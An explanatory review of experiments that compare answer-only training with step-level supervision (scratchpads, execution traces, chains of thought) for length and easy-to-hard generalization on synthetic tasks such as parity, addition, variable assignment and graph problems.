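# Does Supervising Intermediate Steps Help Models Go from Easy to Hard Synthetic Problems?

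## What is being compared, and what makes an instance harder?

Easy-to-hard transfer is the accuracy that a machine-learning model reaches on problems harder than any in its training data. Language models might improve on this measure if they train on worked solutions, which include every intermediate step as well as the question and the answer. Researchers often test this idea on synthetic tasks, problems that a short program generates, such as adding two numbers, finding a route through a graph or predicting what a piece of code prints. The program supplies the correct steps and answer for every instance, and the experimenter controls the difficulty, so they can train a model on instances up to one level and test it on harder ones.

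Much of the interest comes from the problem of supervising capable AI systems. People can label easy problems reliably, but their labels on hard ones cost more and contain more mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites specialised physics questions that PhD students and PhD holders get wrong as much as 40% of the time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the general problem, scalable oversight, as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. One response, listed among the open problems in Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, is to train only on easy tasks with trustworthy labels and hope that the model remains correct on hard ones. (In the related idea of weak-to-strong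 generalization, people do label the hard tasks, but unreliably, as *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) explains.) Researchers disagree about how well this works. Hase and colleagues found that easy data usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard data gave. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which ranked questions by the results of thousands of models, found that transfer between levels is often limited. Both groups had to estimate or annotate the difficulty of their questions after the fact, which introduced uncertainty that a synthetic task removes.

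### How a transformer produces an answer

The models in these experiments are nearly all transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, digits or fragments of words) and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token use information from other tokens. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs all the layers again, so generating twelve tokens takes twelve passes.

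Attention is largely insensitive to token order, so most transformers need a positional encoding to give the network information about each token's position. Some encodings number the positions, while others adjust attention by the distance between two tokens. Google's LaMDA models, which Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, take the second approach. They note that training on short instances may leave the settings for long distances untrained. Positional encoding is therefore a plausible cause when a model fails on long inputs. Some theoretical work omits positional encoding, including *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which analyses a one-layer transformer.

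### What goes into the training target

Parity is the simplest task for showing how answer-only training differs from step-level supervision. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1 1 0 1, answer-only training gives the model only the target 1. Step-level supervision gives it the running parity, 1 0 0 1, followed by the answer 1. Each entry combines the previous entry with the next bit. The first 1 makes the count of ones odd, the second makes it even, the 0 leaves it unchanged, and the last 1 makes it odd again.

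A trace is the written sequence of steps, and a scratchpad is the part of the output that holds it. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "scratchpad" for transformers. In its addition task, the answer-only target for 29 + 57 is 86. The scratchpad target first contains the steps of the school method, in which 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, and 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry. Steps in ordinary language or a looser format are usually called a chain of thought, though synthetic studies often use the two terms interchangeably. Anil and colleagues, for instance, also wrote parity as a story about people who do or do not flip a coin, with a sentence for the state of the coin after each person.

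An execution trace records the successive states of a program or algorithm as it runs. Nye and colleagues had their models write out each line of Python in the order of execution, with the values of all local variables after that line runs. For programs that assign true or false to variables, Anil and colleagues used a more compact trace that copies the program and adds a comment with the value each line has just set. In the example below, the code on the left is the input, and the trace adds the comments.

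```
a = True       # a = True
b = False      # b = False
c = not a      # c = False
d = not b      # d = True
e = a          # e = True
f = c and d    # f = False
print(f)
```

Traces can come from other procedures. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on logs of the A* search algorithm, which list every maze cell the search opens or closes before giving the path. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) used formal proofs in propositional logic that include dead ends and finish with a true or false tag.

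Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which rises as the model gives the correct tokens less probability. Both Anil and colleagues and Tong and colleagues computed the loss only on the target, not on the question. For 1 1 0 1, the loss therefore covers one token in answer-only training and five in training with the trace. At test time, both models receive only the question. The answer-only model must answer immediately, while the model trained with step-level supervision must first write its own trace.

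Training also differs from testing in that each token of the trace follows the correct earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing, and it gives the model no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. For example, a model at test time might begin the trace for 1 1 0 1 with 1 1 instead of 1 0. If it makes the remaining updates correctly, it writes 1 1 1 0 and answers 0, which is wrong even though three of its four updates were right.

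### Input length, step count and depth

Anil and colleagues describe the difficulty of an instance by its length, which is the number of changes applied one after another to an initial state. The model has to predict the final state. This description fits nearly any sequential task. In parity, the state is a single bit that starts at even, and every 1 in the input flips it. Huang and colleagues use the same scheme for chains of variables, where a longer chain is a harder instance. For example, if a = −1, b = +a and c = −b, then b is −1 and c is +1.

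This number need not match the size of the input. The string 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 has eight bits but only two state changes, while 1 1 0 1 has half as many bits and three changes. Anil and colleagues exploited the difference in one version of the task, where they fixed the string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. (The trace still has one entry per bit, so its length follows the input and not the step count.)

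The program above has an input length of seven lines but a step count of five, because the line that sets e has no effect on f and a solver could skip it. The longest dependency chain, whose length Anil and colleagues call computational graph depth, runs from a through c to f and contains only three assignments. The gap between five and three matters because a transformer works on all positions of its input in parallel. A method that goes line by line makes five updates in sequence, while one that resolves several lines at once can set a and b together, then c and d, then f, and finish in three rounds. Depth also depends on the method. Computing parity from left to right takes a chain as long as the string, but a solver that combines the bits in pairs, and then the results in pairs, needs only two rounds for four bits.

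A problem can also require steps that its text doesn't mention. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) use iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems whose difficulty is the number of operations needed to solve them. One example has four sentences of facts, one of them irrelevant, but takes five operations because two of the quantities are totals that the text never mentions. They train on problems of up to 15 operations and test on problems of 20 to 23.

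Easy-to-hard transfer is called length generalization when harder instances have longer inputs, more steps or both. Instances within the range used in training are in-distribution and all others are out-of-distribution, but out-of-distribution instances are not always harder. For example, Valmeekam and colleagues test their models on mazes from generators not used in training, which changes the layout but not necessarily the number of moves. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between easy-to-hard transfer, from three-step to five-step plans, and transfer to a new representation of the same procedure.

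Even when a measure of difficulty is well chosen, other properties of the problems usually change with it. Tong and colleagues split their proofs at the median length, training on the shorter ones and testing on the longer ones. In the set of statements built only from "implies", 99% of the training statements were true, compared with 14% of the test statements. A model that had merely learned to answer "true" would therefore fail on most of the longer proofs for a reason unrelated to their length. In iGSM, by contrast, longer problems are a little easier in one respect, because the share with no irrelevant facts rises from 38% at 15 operations to 60% at 23.

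### Three scores that can disagree

Final-answer accuracy is the share of outputs with the right answer. Exact match is stricter and requires every token to be right, including the trace. Per-step accuracy is the share of individual trace steps that are correct. These measures can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a model computes the parity of 40-bit strings, performs each update correctly 99% of the time with independent errors, and copies the last entry of its trace as the answer. The whole trace is right in 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of cases. The answer is right in (1 + 0.98⁴⁰)/2, or 72%, because a second error cancels the first. Per-step accuracy is 99% if a step counts as correct whenever it follows from the previous entry, but only about 84% if each entry is compared with the reference trace, because one error makes every later entry wrong until the next error.

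Measured results show the same spread. Tong and colleagues checked 100 generated proofs from the "implies" set, all for statements with longer proofs than those in training. The true-or-false label was right in 59% of cases, the output matched the reference exactly in 1%, and on average the first 73.5% of the proof steps were valid. Each figure is hard to interpret alone. About 86% of the longer statements are false, so always answering "false" would have beaten 59%. Exact match, by contrast, understates performance because it rejects valid proofs that differ from the reference. Across their four sets of statements, eight of the 52 valid proofs of true statements did so.

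A right answer can also follow a wrong trace. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model only on valid traces, then used a program to check the traces it wrote. At 15 operations, the top of the training range, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did, and in more than half of those cases the trace was well-formed and its arithmetic correct, so the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. For instance, a step may use the wrong quantity when two quantities have the same value. Valmeekam and colleagues also report correct paths after invalid search logs. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in small pretrained models on question answering, with correct traces preceding wrong answers in up to 5.5%, 51.8% and 94.8% of samples on three question sets. Answer-only models write no trace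 to check, so final-answer accuracy is the only one of the three scores that allows a full comparison between the two kinds of training.

### Why a trace might help

One reason is that a trace gives the model more computation at test time. An answer-only model has to reach its answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, however many steps the problem takes. As Nye and colleagues argued when they proposed the scratchpad, each token of a trace adds another pass, and the trace stores intermediate results that later passes can use. Huang and colleagues review results from complexity theory that give this argument some support. A transformer of fixed depth that writes no steps can express only what shallow, highly parallel circuits can compute, but if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length, it can also express problems that researchers conjecture to be inherently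 sequential. Parity is not one of these problems, so an answer-only model could in principle solve it, though training may not find the solution.

The other reason is that a trace supplies labels for sub-results. Answer-only training on parity gives one bit of feedback for the whole string, which doesn't show where the computation went wrong. With the trace, each step has its own label, and the rule for each step (combine the last entry with the next bit) is the same whether the string has four bits or four hundred. An experiment could separate the two reasons, because a trace of meaningless filler tokens would add computation without adding labels.

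Both benefits require the model to write a longer trace correctly as the instance grows. For a string of four hundred bits, the answer-only model still has to get only one token right, while the model with a trace has to write four hundred entries, find the right bit for each and stop in the right place.

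## Do models trained on steps beat models trained on answers on longer instances?

Step-level supervision could improve accuracy on long instances by helping a model learn the instances in its training range, or by helping it stay accurate beyond that range. These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose two models train on sums of numbers with up to eight digits. The scratchpad model scores 95% at eight digits and 60% at ten, while the answer-only model scores 5% and 0%. The scratchpad model leads by 60 points at ten digits, but it already led by 90 at eight, so these scores don't suggest that the steps extended the range. A cleaner test is to compare how much accuracy two models lose on longer instances when both do equally well in-distribution. Only some published comparisons allow this.

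### Addition

An early favourable result came from addition. In 2021, Nye and colleagues took transformers that had already been trained on web documents and dialogue, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Some were trained to write only the answer, and others to write the school-method scratchpad first. The test set contained 10,000 new problems from the trained range, 1,000 with nine digits and 1,000 with ten.

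Scratchpad models above a certain size solved addition problems of up to eight digits, the longest in training. On nine and ten digits their accuracy rose steadily with model size, while the answer-only models failed completely. But the answer-only models also failed on the lengths they were trained on, even at 1 billion parameters, so they had no skill at eight digits that could have carried over to nine. The scratchpad made addition easier to learn under these conditions, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also slowed the loss of accuracy beyond eight digits. Training was also short, at 5,000 updates of 32 examples each. With longer training, the answer-only models might have caught up on problems of up to eight digits.

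In another task from the same paper, the model computes the value of a polynomial, and the scratchpad lists the value of each term before the total. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the terms are −7, 7 and 5, and the answer is 5. The training and test polynomials had the same range of degrees and coefficients, so the task measures only the scratchpad's benefit on in-distribution problems, not on harder ones. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters solved 31.8% of the test problems without the scratchpad and 50.7% with it.

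### Parity and variable assignment

A year later, Anil and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion with parity and variable assignment (the task with short true-or-false programs). Their answer-only experiments used LaMDA models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. For variable assignment, they trained the models on programs of 3 to 8 lines and tested them on programs of up to 19, choosing programs in which almost every line affects the answer. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in the trained range and fell rapidly beyond it. The largest model did little better than the smallest.

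A control experiment indicates how little the answer-only models had learned about long programs. Anil and colleagues trained another model on the same programs with the lines in random order. That model could learn statistical hints, such as which operations tend to go with which answers, but it could not learn to execute a program in sequence. On programs longer than those in training, it did about as well as the models trained on lines in the right order.

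The answer-only parity models were trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested on strings of 3 to 40 bits. The appendix's general description of the parity data has the same 40-bit maximum for testing but gives a training range of 3 to 20 bits. The text does not specify whether either range applies to the scratchpad runs. Accuracy again fell beyond the trained lengths, and larger models did not fix the problem.

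Fine-tuning with a scratchpad had much the same outcome on both tasks. The models were almost perfect in-distribution, did poorly on longer instances and gained nothing from scale. This comparison is more informative than the one on addition because both kinds of training succeeded in-distribution and failed on longer instances. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, since the datasets held 1 million bit strings and 1.5 million programs. Anil and colleagues attribute the scratchpad failures mainly to attention to irrelevant tokens, and they had more success when they put worked examples in the prompt.

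Anil and colleagues also found that parity models with the same architecture and data, and nearly the same in-distribution loss, performed very differently on longer strings depending on the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into an update). If a study trains each kind of model with only one setting, a lucky setting could therefore look like an effect of training on steps. They used the largest learning rates that kept training stable, because these gave the best results on long instances.

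### Six tasks and five ways of encoding position

Addition and parity differ in many ways, so the conflict between these two papers could have several causes. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared more tasks, using the same training settings, 100,000 examples and three random starting points for each. They trained models with 107 million parameters from scratch on addition, polynomial evaluation, sorting, summation of digits, parity and LEGO, a task with chains of variables that each equal 1 or −1.

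They also varied the positional encoding, in case a poor choice had hidden the benefit of the steps. One option numbered the positions, and three used the distance between tokens: the learned adjustment from Google's T5 model, a fixed penalty on distant tokens called ALiBi, and Rotary, which rotates the vectors that attention compares. The fifth option was no positional encoding. Without a scratchpad, models with no encoding matched or beat those with T5's method on longer instances, and both groups beat the other three.

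The trace format varied too. Kazemnejad and colleagues divided each step into five components that they could include or omit. In the first step of 53726 + 1917, these are:

- the digits to be added, 6 and 7
- the calculation, 6 + 7 = 13
- the resulting digit, 3
- the new carry, 1
- the part of the problem still to do, 5372 + 191.

The scratchpad helped on addition and on none of the other five tasks, whatever the positional encoding or format. Even on addition, models with T5's encoding or none again did best, so the scratchpad did not make up for a poor encoding. These models split their attention between tokens close to the current step and tokens far back in the sequence, while models with ALiBi attended mostly to nearby tokens. A poor encoding probably does not explain the failures that Anil and colleagues observed either, because LaMDA uses T5's encoding.

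Two details limit what these results can show. Kazemnejad and colleagues compare the formats by average rank, which shows which format did better but not by how much. They also lowered the maximum training length from 20 to 8 for tasks with a scratchpad, because long traces exhausted the computer's memory. The answer-only models in this comparison appear to have had the same limit, but the paper's wording leaves this unclear. If those models trained on lengths of up to 20, they had an advantage. The researchers usually tested on instances up to twice the maximum training length, which would be 16 here.

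The answer-only models in this study were perfect or nearly perfect in-distribution on most tasks, with about a tenth as many parameters as the largest model in Nye and colleagues' addition experiment. They trained for 40,000 updates of 64 examples, which is 16 times as many examples in total as in that experiment. This makes it more plausible that the earlier answer-only models needed only more training, but doesn't prove it, since the tasks and models differ.

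### Arithmetic on graphs

More recent work has used a task that models trained only on answers do not master even within the trained range. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, generated networks of variables that depend on one another. Each problem gives the values of some variables and equations for the rest, and the model has to work out every value. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For instance, if x₂₃ is 22 and x₉₁ is 8, their product is 176, which becomes 15.

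The researchers trained transformers from scratch on graphs of up to 32 nodes (variables) and tested them on graphs of up to 128. A graph counted as solved only if the model got every node right. For each method, they searched over depth, size and positional encoding and reported the best configuration, which reduces the risk that a single bad setting decided the comparison.

One group of models, called end-to-end, had to output all the values directly. Another group learned to write a chain of thought that works through the nodes in an order where each depends only on earlier ones. At each node, these models repeated the equation, substituted the known values and computed the result. The end-to-end models failed on all but small graphs, even well within the trained range. The chain-of-thought models solved nearly all graphs of up to 32 nodes and still solved some of up to about 40, but their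 accuracy fell quickly beyond that.

The strict scoring explains little of this fall. If a model solves 99% of 32-node graphs, and errors at different nodes are independent and equally likely, it should solve 0.99⁴, or 96%, of 128-node graphs, which have four times as many nodes. The chain-of-thought models did far worse, so their individual steps became less reliable as the graphs grew.

The end-to-end baseline is also not quite the usual answer-only training, because its target is the value of every node and so contains the same intermediate results as the trace. The chain-of-thought model differs mainly in writing the values one at a time, which lets it use each one in the next calculation. The large gap between the two models within the trained range is therefore more direct evidence for the benefit of working in sequence (and of repeating the equations) than for the benefit of having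 labels for sub-results.

Altabaa and colleagues proposed a third kind of model that did much better. It is recurrent, meaning it applies the same block of layers repeatedly to the whole problem. The number of passes grows in proportion to the depth of the graph. On each pass, the model should compute the nodes whose inputs it computed on the previous pass, so it can handle many nodes at once.

This model writes no trace, but it does receive step labels, which the researchers apply to its hidden states (the vectors inside the network). If vᵢ is the true value of node i and v̂ᵢ(t) is the value that a simple readout predicts from the hidden state after pass t, the training loss for the steps is:

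L = Σₜ Σᵢ 1[depth(i) ≤ t] · ℓ(v̂ᵢ(t), vᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. After the first pass, the loss covers only the nodes whose values the problem states. After the second, it also covers the nodes that depend directly on them, and so on. So the model gets a label for each stage of the calculation, as a model with a scratchpad does.

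With these labels alone, the recurrent model outperformed chain of thought on large graphs, but its accuracy gradually declined as the graphs grew. The researchers improved it by converting the hidden states to discrete symbols after each pass, which stops small errors from building up. They then corrupted some values during training to teach the model to correct mistakes. With both additions, it solved nearly all graphs at every size tested, up to four times the largest in training.

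A recurrent model without step labels did only slightly better than the ordinary end-to-end models. Unlike the model trained on steps, it also ran a fixed number of passes, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The results do show that training on steps can help a model work far beyond its trained range on this task, at least when the architecture repeats the same operation at every stage. An ordinary transformer trained on a written version of the steps extended its range much less.

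### Mixing examples with and without steps

The studies above train separate models on each kind of target. *To Think or Not to Think* (Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi et al., 2025) instead varies the share of examples that include the steps. Its main task is unusual because each training sequence has its own randomly generated procedure, which the model must infer from the 40 examples in the sequence. In the basic version, an example has four input tokens and a chain of four more tokens. A small random neural network computes each chain token from four earlier tokens, and the last chain token is the answer. Some examples show the whole chain and others show only the answer.

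A parameter α controls how many training examples include their chains. For sequence number j out of T, the probability that an example includes its chain is (j/T)^α, and the researchers shuffle the sequences before training. The average share of examples with steps is about 1/(α + 1), which is 100% when α is 0, about a third when α is 2, and approaches zero as α goes to infinity. At test time, the researchers can begin a model's output with a marker that makes it either write the chain first or answer immediately. This lets them compare both kinds of output from the same weights.

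Within the trained range, the benefit of steps depended on the prompt. After training only on examples with steps, the largest model (12 layers, about 730 million parameters) reached 93% accuracy when every example in the prompt showed its steps, but only 18% when none did. A model trained with α = 2 reached 78% when no example in the prompt showed steps, about as good as a model that was trained on answers alone and answered directly. Training only on examples with steps had made the first model dependent on seeing steps in the prompt.

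The advantage of steps disappeared on longer chains. Kothapalli and colleagues trained models on chains of four tokens, or on a mixture of three and four, and tested them on chains of five and six. For models of every size trained only on chains of four, accuracy on chains of five was highest when the prompt contained no chains, whether the model wrote its steps or answered directly. Including chains in the prompt lowered accuracy less in larger models, but still did not improve it. Adding chains of three to the training data did not raise the best accuracy on longer chains either.

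In a separate test, the input grew from four tokens to five while the chain length stayed at four. The largest model reached at most about 28% accuracy after training on a single length and 38% after training on the mixture. Direct answers were about as accurate as answers given after a chain, and sometimes more accurate. Kothapalli and colleagues attribute this to models failing to write the required number of steps. That explanation would better fit the results on longer chains, because this test required no more steps than the models had seen in training.

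They got a different result when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with about 7 billion parameters, on a similar task with strings of letters. Each step joins the second halves of two earlier strings and moves every letter one place forward in the alphabet. For example, "planet" and "forest" give "netest" and then "ofuftu". The model scored zero before fine-tuning. After training on 1,000 prompts with chains of three strings, it reached 67.5% accuracy in-distribution when all the examples had steps. On longer inputs, and on chains of four and five strings, it did best when it wrote the steps first.

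### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Task and models | Trained on | Tested up to | Answer-only training | Step-level supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Addition; pretrained, 2M to 1B parameters | 1 to 8 digits | 10 digits | Fails within and beyond the range | Succeeds within the range above a certain size; improves with size beyond it |
| Anil and colleagues | Parity; pretrained LaMDA | 10 to 21 bits (answer-only runs) | 40 bits | Near-perfect within the range, poor beyond it | Much the same |
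| Anil and colleagues | Variable assignment; pretrained LaMDA | 3 to 8 lines | 19 lines | Near-perfect within the range, poor beyond it | Much the same |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Addition; 107M parameters, from scratch | Up to length 8 with scratchpad | Length 16, by the usual procedure | Worse than with steps | Better, with every encoding |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Five other tasks; same models | Up to length 8 with scratchpad | Length 16, by the usual procedure | Near-perfect within the range on most tasks | No benefit |
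| Altabaa and colleagues | Arithmetic on graphs; from scratch | Up to 32 nodes | 128 nodes | Fails on all but small graphs (target includes every node) | Written steps hold to about 40 nodes; labelled hidden states, with the other changes, to 128 |
| Kothapalli and colleagues | Random procedures; 243M to 730M parameters, from scratch | Chains of 4, or of 3 and 4 | Chains of 6 | Best on chains of 5 with answer-only prompts | No clear advantage on longer chains |
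| Kothapalli and colleagues | Letter strings; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chains of 3 | Chains of 5 | Lower best accuracy | Higher best accuracy |

Written steps gave the largest advantages in two studies, one on eight-digit addition and one on graphs. These were also the only two studies in which the answer-only models failed within the trained range. When answer-only training succeeded in that range, written steps usually gave no advantage on longer instances. The evidence that steps help a model learn the range it is trained on is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they help it solve longer instances.

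Addition remains an exception, since it was the only task on which Kazemnejad and colleagues found a benefit. Traces differ in whether they repeat the input. The addition trace of Nye and colleagues repeats the remaining digits at every step, so the next pair is always nearby. The parity trace of Anil and colleagues contains only the running parity, so the model has to find the matching bit in the original string. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues switched the repeated input on and off, the scratchpad still helped only on addition, so repeating the input this way was not enough to give the other tasks the same advantage.

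The studies also test at very different distances from the training data. Ten digits is 1.25 times the length of the longest numbers that Nye and colleagues trained on, and 40 nodes is 1.25 times the size of the largest graphs used to train the chain-of-thought models of Altabaa and colleagues. Anil and colleagues tested at about 1.9 times the trained length on parity and 2.4 times on variable assignment. A model that generalizes only modestly beyond its training data could therefore appear to succeed in the first two studies and fail in the third. But distance can't be the only factor, because the five-token chains of Kothapalli and colleagues are also 1.25 times the trained length, and steps gave no clear advantage there.

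Kothapalli and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining data explains why Qwen did better with steps while their models trained from scratch did not. But the pretrained models that Anil and colleagues tested still failed on longer instances with a scratchpad, and in their initial tests, starting from random weights often seemed to give similar results. Kothapalli and colleagues also used two tasks of different difficulty. The letter task uses one transformation throughout, which a model can learn during fine-tuning, while the other requires the model to infer new transformations from every prompt. Training a model from scratch on the letter task would help separate the effects of pretraining and the simpler rule.

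## What happens when the number of steps grows but the input does not?

In most direct comparisons of answer-only training and step-level supervision, harder instances also have longer inputs, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of several changes. When a parity string grows from 20 to 40 bits, the model has to make more updates. Some of the bits are also at positions, or at distances from the trace, that never occurred in training. And each update uses one bit out of 40 instead of one out of 20, so there are more irrelevant tokens that the model could attend to by mistake.

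Graph tasks have the same problem. *Less is More* (2025) tests language models on graph questions that need longer written searches than most of the training questions. The training graphs had at most 500 edges, while the test graphs had no such limit, and the extra edges probably caused some of the difficulty.

Anil and colleagues tried to separate the causes of failure on longer strings in parity models with a scratchpad. They added filler tokens on both sides of the string and of the trace, so that the total length never changed and the bit needed for each update was always the same distance away. This removed the unseen positions and helped somewhat, but the models still did poorly on longer strings. When they also hid every token not needed for the current update, the models handled longer strings perfectly, although these strings still took more updates. So on parity, a larger number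 of updates was not enough to cause the failure.

### Parity with 30 bits throughout

A simpler way to remove the effect of length is to keep every input the same size. Anil and colleagues did this with 30-bit strings that differed only in the number of ones. They trained answer-only models on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested them on strings with 1 to 30.

Accuracy was 100% within the trained range and no better than guessing outside it. The drop was even sharper than when string length varied, so unseen input positions cannot fully explain why answer-only models fail.

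Anil and colleagues conclude from the pattern of errors that the models count the ones and then convert the count to an answer. When a string contained far more ones than zeros, or the reverse, the models tended to give a fixed answer. The correct answer alternates as the number of ones goes from 21 to 22 to 23, so accuracy swung between almost 100% and 0%. Attention makes counting easy because it can average over all the tokens at once. But if a model learns the answer for each count separately, learning that 19 ones means odd and 20 means even does not help it with 21.

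These models also failed on strings with fewer than ten ones, which need fewer state changes than any string in training. They had therefore learned a rule that failed both above and below a particular range of counts, rather than a procedure that breaks down only after too many steps.

The test doesn't show whether a scratchpad would have helped. A model that writes the running parity would make 30 updates on every string, however many bits were ones, so strings with more ones would no longer be harder for it in any obvious way.

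### Dependency depth and the number of lines

Anil and colleagues also studied the opposite case, in which the input grows but the longest chain of dependent steps does not. They trained a 255-million-parameter answer-only model on true-or-false programs of up to about 16 lines and tested it on programs of up to 32 lines. These programs were more varied than those in the main variable-assignment experiment. Many lines set a variable to a constant or had no effect on the answer, so a long program can have a short dependency chain.

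The length of this chain, the computational graph depth, predicted errors better than the number of lines did. During training, the model learned programs with shallow dependencies, even long ones, before deeper ones. On 20-line programs, which were longer than any in training, accuracy at each depth was about the same as before. The extra lines added new positions and more irrelevant text, but they barely affected accuracy as long as the depth was familiar.

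This helps explain why answer-only models did so badly in the main experiment, where almost every line affected the answer and adding lines also lengthened the dependency chain. However, the result is limited to answer-only training. A model that writes out the value after each line has to produce a longer trace for a longer program, whatever the program's depth.

### The cycle task

The best-known test of written steps on inputs of constant size is the cycle task in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). The model receives a list of one-way connections between nodes and must decide whether a path leads from one named node to another. The graph is either a single large cycle that contains both named nodes, in which case the answer is 1, or two separate cycles with one of the nodes in each, in which case the answer is 0.

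The trace comes from depth-first search, an algorithm that follows one path as far as it goes before trying another. In a cycle, each node has only one outgoing connection, so the search never has to choose. It starts at the first named node and follows the arrows until it finds the second or returns to the start. Here are two small instances with six nodes each, both asking about a path from a to t:

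```
NOT CONNECTED
Graph:   a → x → q → a      n → y → t → n
Input:   a>x; n>y; q>a; t>n; y>t; x>q; a?t;
Trace:   a>x>q>a; 0

CONNECTED
Graph:   a → x → q → t → n → y → a
Input:   q>t; y>a; a>x; n>y; x>q; t>n; a?t;
Trace:   a>x>q>t; 1
```

Abbe and colleagues chose graphs made of cycles, where every node has one edge (connection) in and one out, to prevent shortcuts. They first tried random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, on which an answer-only model reached about 80% accuracy. But a rule that only checks whether the first node has any outgoing edge and the second has any incoming edge reaches about 82%. When they tested the model on cycles, its accuracy dropped to 50%, the level of chance.

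To test easy-to-hard transfer, they kept every graph at 24 nodes and 24 edges and doubled the number of steps:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Not connected | Cycles of 6 and 18 nodes, with the search starting in the smaller one | Two cycles of 12 nodes |
| Connected | One cycle of 24 nodes, with the target 6 steps away | One cycle of 24 nodes, with the target 12 steps away |
| Steps in the trace | 6 | 12 |

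Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters from scratch on these traces. It soon reached perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on the test graphs. The test graphs do not have longer lists of edges, and each step uses the same operation as in training (find the edge that leaves the current node and write down where it goes). The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the length of the trace and the number of steps.

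This experiment has no answer-only counterpart. A model of the same size trained only on answers could not learn cycle graphs of 14 or more nodes within 100,000 updates, so it would have had no skill at 24 nodes to transfer.

### What else changes in the cycle task

The output gets longer with each added step, even though the input stays the same size. Abbe and colleagues treat each node name as one token, so a list of 24 edges and a question take up 100 tokens. A six-step trace with its answer adds 15 tokens, and a twelve-step trace adds 27. The last 12 tokens of a test output therefore fall at positions the model never encountered in training, which matters because the model learns a separate encoding for each position. Encodings based on distance might do better, but Abbe and colleagues argue that these would not solve the problem, because each new step is still further from the question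 than the last. They report no experiment on the cycle task to support this argument.

A less visible problem is that every training trace has six steps, whether the search finds the target or, when there is no path, returns to its start. The rule "follow six edges, then stop and answer" therefore fits the training data just as well as the intended rule, "follow edges until you reach the start or the target". A model that learned the first rule would fail at twelve steps even if it could follow edges perfectly. Training on a mixture of lengths would have encouraged the model to check the current node before stopping.

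The graphs also change shape, from cycles of 6 and 18 nodes in training to two cycles of 12 in testing. This affects only half of the test, since the connected graphs are single cycles of 24 nodes in both. Abbe and colleagues found that the model could solve the longer instances when it used an inductive scratchpad, which computes each new state from only the question and the last state. That comparison used the same graphs, so their new shapes are unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. The growing trace is a better explanation, but the inductive scratchpad both hides earlier steps and reuses familiar positions, so its success doesn't show which change mattered.

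### Newer tests with both kinds of training

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) compares answers alone with written steps on a task where the input stays the same size. The model receives ten successive states of a row of 20 cells, each of which is 0 or 1. A hidden rule sets each cell's next value from the current values of that cell and the two cells on each side of it. The model must infer the rule and predict the row one, two, three or four updates later. The test rules do not appear in training.

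A four-layer transformer trained only on the final row predicted it exactly in 95% of cases one update ahead, 40% two ahead and under 25% three or four ahead. With training on written intermediate rows, accuracy was almost perfect up to four updates. Adding layers sharply improved the answer-only models at two or more updates, while widening the layers had little effect, which fits the idea that dependency depth matters. But the researchers trained a separate answer-only model for each number of updates, so the experiment shows that written steps help a model learn longer calculations, not that they help it go beyond those it has practised.

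*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) tests this kind of transfer, and its result favours answer-only training. Each problem gives statements of the form "A is B", which are edges in a graph, then asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting node. Cheng and Zhang trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on 400,000 problems that take three to six hops (edges along the shortest path), then tested them on problems of seven to twelve hops. One model answered immediately, while another first wrote the statements along the shortest path.

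Within the trained range, the model that wrote its steps was more accurate than the answer-only model, although its accuracy fell as the number of hops rose. On longer problems, it did worst of the five models in the study. The two that did best carried hidden vectors from step to step and, like the answer-only model, were trained without written steps.

Each test graph has two separate parts with 14 nodes apiece and 38 edges in total, whether the path takes seven hops or twelve. But each part has six nodes off the main path at seven hops and only one at twelve. Longer problems therefore have fewer side branches that could mislead a search, and the extra edges all lead to the few nodes that remain off the path.

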